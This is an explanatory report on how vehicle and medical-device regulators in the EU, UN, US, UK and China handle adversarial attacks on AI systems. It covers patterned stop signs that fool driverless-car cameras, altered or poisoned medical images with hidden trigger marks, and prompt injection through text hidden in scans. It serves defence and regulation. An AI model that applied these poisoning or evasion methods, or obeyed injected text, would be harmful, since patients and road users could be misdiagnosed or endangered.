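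The manufacturer has to submit what amounts to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle will not increase the risk to passengers and other road users compared with manually driven vehicles, overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The suggested target, given in a footnote, is one death per 10 million hours of operation, though the manufacturer may justify another measure.

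A manufacturer would need to run its vehicles for about 30 million hours without a death to show at 95% confidence that it meets this target, according to Kalra and Paddock's method. A hundred vehicles running day and night would take 34 years, so the manufacturer has to base most of its case on scenarios, simulation and analysis.

For some scenarios, the law draws an exact line between crashes that the vehicle must avoid and crashes that it may not be able to avoid. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever

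time to collision > v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2.

Here v is the closing speed, β is the strongest braking the law assumes (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the time needed to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the limit is 0.67 seconds, or a gap of about 3.3 metres. The earlier example of a cut-in at 20 metres left 4 seconds, so the vehicle would have to avoid that crash. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A tester can use this formula to remove unavoidable crashes from the results of a search.

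If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Waymo's car in Santa Monica slowed by at least 18 km/h before it struck the child, so it would have been a borderline case under this rule.

The law has no similar formula for reading signs. It requires the vehicle to obey the traffic rules and lists stop signs among the objects a manufacturer should consider when designing scenarios. The required road tests include changing speed limits, roadworks and junctions with different rights of way, but no altered signs. The nearest requirement is that the manufacturer demonstrate "adequate robustness" against faulty sensor data and adverse environmental conditions.

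An authority may test any performance requirement and add its own scenarios, so it could use a patterned stop sign on the test track, but it is not required to. This attack also fits poorly into the law's categories of failure. A missed detection falls under operational safety, while cyber threats fall under Regulation No. 155. The manufacturer's analysis must cover "intentional tampering" with the driving system, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign is tampering with the road rather than the system.

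The strongest argument for including the attack is that the law requires a vehicle not to create unreasonable risk by misinterpreting its surroundings, whatever the cause. But that law does not mention adversarial examples. The EU AI Act mentions them but leaves type-approved vehicles largely to vehicle law.

Authorities spot-check the manufacturer's work rather than repeat all of it. The European Commission requires them to check whether the safety argument is logical and whether the company actually built the safeguards it describes. They also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures by which it finds and fixes hazards. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw the certificate if it discovers major failings that the manufacturer doesn't address immediately.

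The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis and must let the authority inspect it. The manufacturer would probably keep a red-team report on stop signs with that analysis, so a buyer who wants to read the report would have to ask for it.

### When simulation counts as evidence

The European Commission allows manufacturers to use simulation, but it can't replace the minimum set of physical tests that the approval authority must conduct or witness. To use simulation for other scenarios, the manufacturer has to show what its simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, that its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and that it suits the vehicle and its conditions of use.

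To validate a simulator, the manufacturer compares its results with physical tests. The manufacturer must list the scenarios used for the comparison, state their limits and justify how much disagreement it accepts. It must also store every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval, measure how much randomised results vary and be able to repeat a randomised run exactly. The assessment then defines the range of conditions in which the authority may accept simulated evidence.

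The law sets no limit on acceptable disagreement, so much depends on how the manufacturer reports it. An overall figure can hide much larger errors at longer distances, as it did for Yuan and Zhang's modelled scenes. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that a simulator's errors can also differ between driving programs, so an assessor should ask whether the comparison used the software submitted for approval.

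One clause appears to stop the authority from overruling the manufacturer on whether its simulation team is competent. The authority can still examine the team's training records and the simulator's results.

UN experts are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

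### The UN rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, with the same content but under different treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one can sell in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement that has no such arrangement, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The 1998 agreement's version is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

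The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. That schedule is later than the one in WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

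Both UN Regulation No. 185 and the global technical regulation rely on a safety case instead of fixed test procedures. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the global regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and that the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles after sale.

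A safety case for a driverless taxi might claim that the taxi stops at every stop sign on its routes, even if its camera can't read the sign. The argument could be that the taxi also has a map of all the signs, and the evidence could include test drives past covered signs. If a red team hides a sign from the camera with a printed pattern, it shows that one of the two safeguards can fail. To refute the claim, it must find a place where the map fails too, such as a junction with a stop sign too new to be on the map. If the manufacturer's argument relied on the camera alone, hiding the sign from the camera would be enough to refute it.

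Authorities will have to judge such cases before the official guidance is ready. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft covers the structure of a safety case, the credibility of simulators and additional tests by the authority. The plan is to submit it as an official document for the forum's March 2027 session, according to the GlobalAutoRegs timetable. A separate reference document on AI is due in June 2027. Neither the summary of the new rules nor the summary of the guidance mentions adversarial examples.

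### Crash reports and voluntary guidance in the United States

NHTSA's main source of routine information is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes. Under the June 2025 version, companies have five days to report a serious crash on a public road if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if property damage exceeds $1,000.

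The order covers crashes, not test results. If a red team makes a car run a stop sign on a test track, or the car runs one on an empty street, the company has nothing to report. The crash reports also don't include the total distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

Federal policy in 2025 concentrated on removing obstacles to automated vehicles. In April, the Department of Transportation announced a framework that reduced some reporting duties and opened an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States. In September, it announced plans to change safety standards that assume a vehicle has a human driver. Neither created a test of how well a car recognises signs. In January, NHTSA had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case.

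The UN vote could eventually bring a safety-case requirement to the United States. In a January 2026 Federal Register notice, *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA explained that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the global regulation. But the agreement doesn't require any country to adopt it. NHTSA also asked the public how the regulation should relate to future US action.

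The clearest official description of attacks on a vehicle's sensors also comes from the US, in NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). It advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, false lidar signals, blinded cameras and inputs that cause machine-learning software to make false detections. The list covers most of the attacks on vehicles in earlier sections, but the advice is voluntary.

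### The UK and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for self-driving vehicles. The government must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and special inspectors can investigate incidents. The Act also makes it a crime to give the government false safety information or to withhold information it has required.

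The Act doesn't mention adversarial examples, and the detailed requirements depend on later regulations. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

In China, a manufacturer needs the industry ministry's permission to sell a new model. The ministry gave its first permits for level 3 cars in December 2025, to two models that may use level 3 automation only on certain roads. A mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Unlike Regulation No. 155, it sets out specific tests. These cover external connections, communications, software updates and data, but not patterns on road signs.

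A planned mandatory standard for level 3 and 4 driving will add more detailed technical requirements to those of the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was complete by late June 2026 and awaiting approval. It includes standardised test scenarios, which could make results from different manufacturers easier to compare.

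### Technical standards that no vehicle law imposes

ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that misses a sign in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The search algorithms described earlier look for these unknown scenarios.

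ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A stop sign partly hidden by a branch therefore falls under ISO 21448, but a sign someone has deliberately altered may not, even if the camera misses both for the same reason. A company that gives the two standards to separate teams could easily find that neither has tested the altered sign.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to the AI components of a vehicle. To comply, a developer must define safety requirements for each component, use suitable training data, test the component, monitor it after release and argue that its remaining errors are tolerable. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle, an independent assessment, and measurements in operation that would reveal if the safety case no longer held. It doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

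No UN, EU or US vehicle law requires manufacturers to be certified to any of these standards. The EU comes closest, because the European Commission requires its assessors to be competent in the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and in ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems. A buyer can still require any of the standards in a contract, along with tests that use altered signs.

### Who must act on a hidden stop sign

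Suppose a red team tests a driverless taxi on a closed road at 30 mph. The taxi runs a stop sign with an optimised pattern in 12 of 20 trials. It stops every time at a plain sign and at a sign with a random pattern of the same size. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody has used the pattern on a public road.

| Where the taxi operates | Who must act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The manufacturer, supervised by the approval authority | No rule names this attack |
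| Countries applying UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer, supervised by the approval authority | Not in force before the end of January 2027 |
| United States | The manufacturer, once it or NHTSA decides that there is a safety defect | A test without a crash triggers no crash report |
| UK | The authorised self-driving entity | The full scheme is not yet in force |
| China | The manufacturer that holds the permit | The standard for automated driving was still awaiting approval in June 2026 |

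If the team discovers this before EU approval, the result belongs in the manufacturer's analysis of situations that its system might misunderstand. After approval, the European Commission requires the manufacturer to have a process for dealing with safety gaps and updating vehicles if necessary. Regulation No. 155 also requires the manufacturer to monitor new threats and respond within a reasonable time. The manufacturer could still argue that the attack is too unlikely to justify a change, and the authority would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

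In the United States, a manufacturer that decides its car has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix the car for free. If the manufacturer decides there is no defect, a red team can petition NHTSA to investigate, and the agency has 120 days to grant or deny the petition. Two earlier recalls would support the petition. Waymo recalled its software over school-bus violations that had caused no collisions, and in 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. But the Jeep researchers had broken into the vehicle's electronics, and a manufacturer could reply that a sign patterned to fool the car is a fault in the road rather than a defect in the car.

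The road authority has to replace the altered sign in any of these countries, but replacing it protects only one junction. The duty to change the software is much weaker for cars like the four Wang and colleagues tested, which only displayed signs to a driver who remained responsible for stopping.

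## What medical device regulators accept as evidence

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, but most companies need the FDA's permission before they can sell diagnostic AI. The agency sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. For a moderate-risk product, the company usually files a 510(k) notification, which has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nothing comparable exists, the company can file a De Novo request. The maker of the first eye-screening product that works without a doctor took this route. High-risk products generally need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

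Some software is exempt from this review. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA considers whether a program supports or replaces a clinician's judgment, and whether the clinician can check the basis of a recommendation. A text assistant for doctors may therefore reach hospitals without a premarket submission. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption.

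A premarket submission must cover both the device's clinical performance and its security against attacks. The FDA treats deliberate attacks mainly as a cybersecurity issue, so red-team results usually belong in the security documents rather than the clinical study.

### Evidence from patients

To show that a model works, a company states the model's intended use and reports its accuracy on patients whose images were not used in training. Medical Device Network counted 1,250 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation in 2025 and reports that many such devices were evaluated mainly with retrospective tests, which use stored cases, or fixed benchmarks. The FDA notes that these tests don't predict how a product will behave when conditions change, which is consistent with the drops in performance that researchers found at new hospitals.

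Clinical accuracy also gives almost no information about resistance to attack. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 cancers in a study using unaltered mammograms. An attacker might be able to make it miss any cancer they choose, and the study result would still be 90%. The 510(k) comparison doesn't show resistance to attack either, because a new product can read scans as well as an older one when both are easy to fool.

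### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly enough to include any device with a USB port. The company must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, a list of the product's software components, and evidence of processes that give "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. It must also release updates regularly and fix critical weaknesses as soon as possible.

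The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or mention adversarial examples. The FDA recommends tests in its cybersecurity guidance of 3 February 2026, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. The guidance isn't binding, and a company may use other methods if they satisfy the law. It replaced a June 2025 version and refers to the agency's new quality management regulation.

The guidance recommends a threat model, which analyzes who could attack the system, where, and what would stop them. The company should assume that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay data sent over it. Mirsky and colleagues had this kind of access when they intercepted scans in a working hospital, so a company that follows the recommendation has to consider altered scans.

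A company doesn't necessarily have to test its model on adversarial examples. If the scanner signs each file and the product rejects any file with a broken signature, the company can instead show that the product blocks attacks that alter files on the network. But signatures can't expose a change made before the scanner signs the file, such as a patch on a camera lens. A red team should test whether the product really rejects altered files, then assume that one gets through and test the model on it.

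The recommended tests include "malformed and unexpected inputs" and fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the software large numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. An adversarial mammogram is a valid file that opens normally, so a product could pass thousands of these tests and still misread the mammogram. Testing random changes is also a poor way to find adversarial ones, as the weighted-sum example in the first section showed.

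Penetration testers, who try to break into the product, have more freedom. The FDA recommends that their report state their independence and expertise, along with the scope, duration, methods and results of the testing. If an outside firm did the work, the company should submit that firm's original report. These details help an assessor judge how hard the testers tried, but testers could spend all their time on passwords and network connections and never attack the model by altering an image.

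The FDA's guidance is stricter about likelihood than the vehicle rules. A carmaker can argue that patterned stop signs are too unlikely to matter, but the FDA says nobody can calculate the probability of a cyber incident from past records, so a lack of recorded attacks on diagnostic models would be a weak defence. The FDA asks companies to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. They may assume the worst case or justify a milder one. If a penetration tester succeeded, they should expect exploitation to become more likely as the product ages.

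The agency also recommends judging the same fault differently when someone could trigger it on purpose. Suppose a model misreads one scan in 5,000 because of an odd pattern at the edge of the image. That may be acceptable if the pattern appears only by chance, but an attacker who can add it to any scan can cause the error every time. A red team that finds a natural adversarial case should therefore report whether someone could reproduce it deliberately.

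A separate recommendation covers attacks that could harm many patients at once. The universal noise pattern that disrupted several pathology models would be a reasonable case to include, particularly if the product shares its foundation model with others. The FDA asks companies in its guidance to assess the security risks of outside suppliers' software as well as their own.

### A draft that already affects reviews

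In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance specifically for AI-enabled devices. It recommends that submissions include a device description, performance evidence and a risk management plan, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It also names threats that ordinary software doesn't face. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists data poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds false or altered data, and attempts to steal a model or infer details from it. Another is "model evasion", the draft's term for altering an input so that a model misclassifies it.

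Poisoning calls for a different test from evasion because the attacker acts before the product goes on sale. An attacker could add chest X-rays to the training data that have a small mark in one corner and are all labelled healthy. The model might then learn to classify any X-ray with the mark as healthy, much as the pneumonia models learned to use differences between hospitals. It would still do well on ordinary X-rays, so a clinical study probably wouldn't reveal the problem. A tester would have to examine where the training data came from and who could change it, and search for marks that alter the result.

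The draft is not binding, and the FDA said when announcing it that it was not for implementation. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version could be late. The draft itself was on the priority list for fiscal 2024 and missed that deadline, according to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (King & Spalding, 2025).

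Companies may still have to answer questions about what the draft covers. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article from the law firm HLC, describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices since the draft appeared. The questions concern data poisoning, control of data and access to personal information, and they extend to products that have a USB port but no internet connection. This is the experience of one firm, which advises companies on such submissions. But if other reviewers ask the same questions, a company that ignores the draft because it isn't binding will probably lose time answering them later.

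HLC also attributes the increase to a report by a standards body, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). In March 2026, AAMI (2026) announced that the FDA had added the report, CR515:2025, to its database of recognised consensus standards. The report covers security threats to machine-learning devices from data collection through design, use and maintenance. AAMI issued it as a short consensus report because a full standard would have taken longer. Recognition lets a company cite the report in its submission, but following the report is voluntary and doesn't show that a product can withstand a given attack.

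### An exam for generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, concerns products that generate text or other open-ended answers. The agency invited comments until 19 October and stressed that the paper is neither guidance nor a statement of the evidence it expects. It did not settle whether it would need new legal powers to implement the ideas.

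The FDA is considering two scales for rating risk. One measures how independently a function acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The other measures how much harm a wrong answer could do. Among the agency's examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the harm scale, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high, although both only provide information. According to Mondaq, the agency is also considering whether a reminder to talk to a doctor makes such advice any less directive.

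Neither scale measures how easily an attacker could cause a wrong answer. A chatbot that accepts photographs from anyone is much easier to attack than the same model behind a hospital login, but both could have the same rating. If the FDA uses the rating to decide how much evidence to require, it will need to consider ease of attack separately.

The proposed evaluation resembles the way doctors qualify, with an exam followed by supervised practice. In the exam, or benchmarking stage, the company would test the finished product as hospitals or patients will use it, not just the underlying foundation model. The FDA lists ten possible elements and would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. One covers adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and conversations that drift from the product's purpose. Refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as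 a failure.

This would make some adversarial testing part of the evidence that a product works, with a pass mark set beforehand, whereas a penetration test mainly produces a list of weaknesses. But Innolitics describes the element as a test of whether the product stays within its intended scope, and the attacks on medical images in an earlier section didn't push models out of scope. Hidden text made the models give a wrong diagnosis while they were doing their assigned task. A company could block every attempt to turn its radiology tool into a general chatbot and still sell a product whose diagnoses can be changed by text hidden in a scan. Any eventual guidance should make clear that this testing should cover text injected into images and patient records.

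Other elements address problems from the same section, including whether answers stay stable when testers repeat or rephrase a question and how results look for different patient groups. Graders should be independent of both the company and the model's developer, and the FDA would apply this condition to a language model used as a judge. The vendor test in which GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested would not meet it.

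The FDA also suggests comparing open-ended answers with those of a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician. This would add the human comparison missing from Pan and colleagues' altered exam questions.

Clinical confirmation follows the benchmarks, and the FDA lists five approaches to it. The right-hand column of the table describes how a red team might use each approach, which goes beyond the FDA's proposal.

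| Approach | What happens | Use in adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product processes stored inputs from real patients | Testers can add altered copies without risk to patients |
| Shadow deployment | It runs in a live clinic, but its answers don't affect care | Testers can insert altered test cases if they keep them out of real records |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the product | Actors can mislead or pressure it |
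| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its answers on real cases | They can grade how harmful each failure would be |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients as they use the product | Attacks on the product could endanger patients |

The early approaches leave the most room for attacks. The FDA says not every product would need a prospective study. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could run benchmarks and keep the test data. This would be particularly useful for adversarial tests, because a company that knows the exact attack prompts can block them without removing the weakness.

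### Relying on checks after sale

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics, a firm that earns its living by preparing FDA submissions, strongly supports this idea and has promoted it since 2024. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a product and one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also points out that the change would save companies money before they have any revenue. In making this case, the firm gives little weight to the patients who would be the first to encounter the unpredicted failures.

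Monitoring is good at detecting common errors. If clinicians review 500 answers a month and the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, they should see about 20 errors instead of 10, which is more than chance would usually produce. An attack on one patient is much harder to detect this way. Clinicians who review 2% of answers have a 2% chance of seeing the altered case, and even if they see it, a scan with the tumour erased would mislead them too. Evidence about targeted attacks therefore has to come from tests before sale or from checks on the files themselves.

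Repeating the tests matters most when the underlying model changes. A developer such as OpenAI may update a foundation model while the device company changes nothing, and resistance to prompt injection could suddenly improve or disappear. The FDA asks how companies should detect such updates. It could also use a predetermined change control plan, in which it approves certain changes and the tests for them in advance. If the plan listed only old attack prompts, it would test the new version poorly, for the same reason that a retest after a fix needs new attacks.

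Device companies often can't inspect the internals of the foundation model they use, so they can't run white-box tests. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file in which the model's developer could confidentially describe the model's training data, safeguards and known medical failures to the agency. This would help reviewers know what to ask, but a description can't replace access to the model, and developers may have little reason to disclose their models' weaknesses.

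Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring or how the levels relate to the three existing device classes. Covington expected formal policy to take months or years. In October, the FDA included draft guidance on generative AI in its priorities for fiscal 2027, but even a draft published on time would not be binding.

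Few products would have to follow it today. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics mentions a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. The two accounts may differ on whether that counts as regulated use of generative AI. This design limits what a successful prompt injection can do, as long as the model can't feed false information into the protocol.

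### The EU and the UK

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation puts most diagnostic software in a class that requires review by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to assess devices. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence, design the software according to the state of the art in information security, and set minimum protections against unauthorised access. These duties resemble the American ones, and the regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples.

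Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A diagnostic model counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's review, and that body will check the AI requirements as part of the same procedure.

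Article 15 is the clearest legal basis for requiring an adversarial test of a diagnostic model, but it sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify which attacks to try. Its phrase "where appropriate" is also open to interpretation. A manufacturer could claim that signed files make attacks on the model irrelevant, and the notified body would have to decide whether the signatures protect against every way an altered image could reach the model.

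The duty will not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, because the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it by a year. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the part of the Act that covers vehicles. If that becomes law, Article 15 will no longer bind device makers directly, but the Commission will have to take the article's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for devices, as it must for vehicles. A hospital that wants an adversarial test before the duty applies can require one in the purchase contract.

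Since 2024, the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has run AI Airlock, an experimental programme in which it works out with selected companies what evidence an AI product needs. Early projects dealt with problems such as invented facts in generated text and monitoring after sale. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale, but the programme could be a good place to develop adversarial tests, because a company can discuss a failure with the regulator before its application depends on the result.

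### What a hospital can find out

The FDA publishes summaries for many of the devices it allows on the market. A 510(k) summary describes the product, its intended use and the tests that support the claim of equivalence. It doesn't have to include the full security file, so the company may have run adversarial tests that aren't in the summary. A statement that the company completed cybersecurity testing doesn't show that anyone attacked the model. In the EU, manufacturers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software.

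The FDA recommends that companies give customers security information, including the product's software components, its network connections, how it responds to suspicious events and when updates will end. This information helps a hospital protect the product from intruders, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to an altered scan.

A hospital can ask for the penetration test report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It should check whether the testers altered valid images or only tried to break into the software, how much they knew about the model, and which version they tested. If they altered images, the report should include results for unaltered and randomly altered copies. A company that relies on signed files should be able to show, using the hospital's archive, that its product rejects a scan after someone changes a single pixel.
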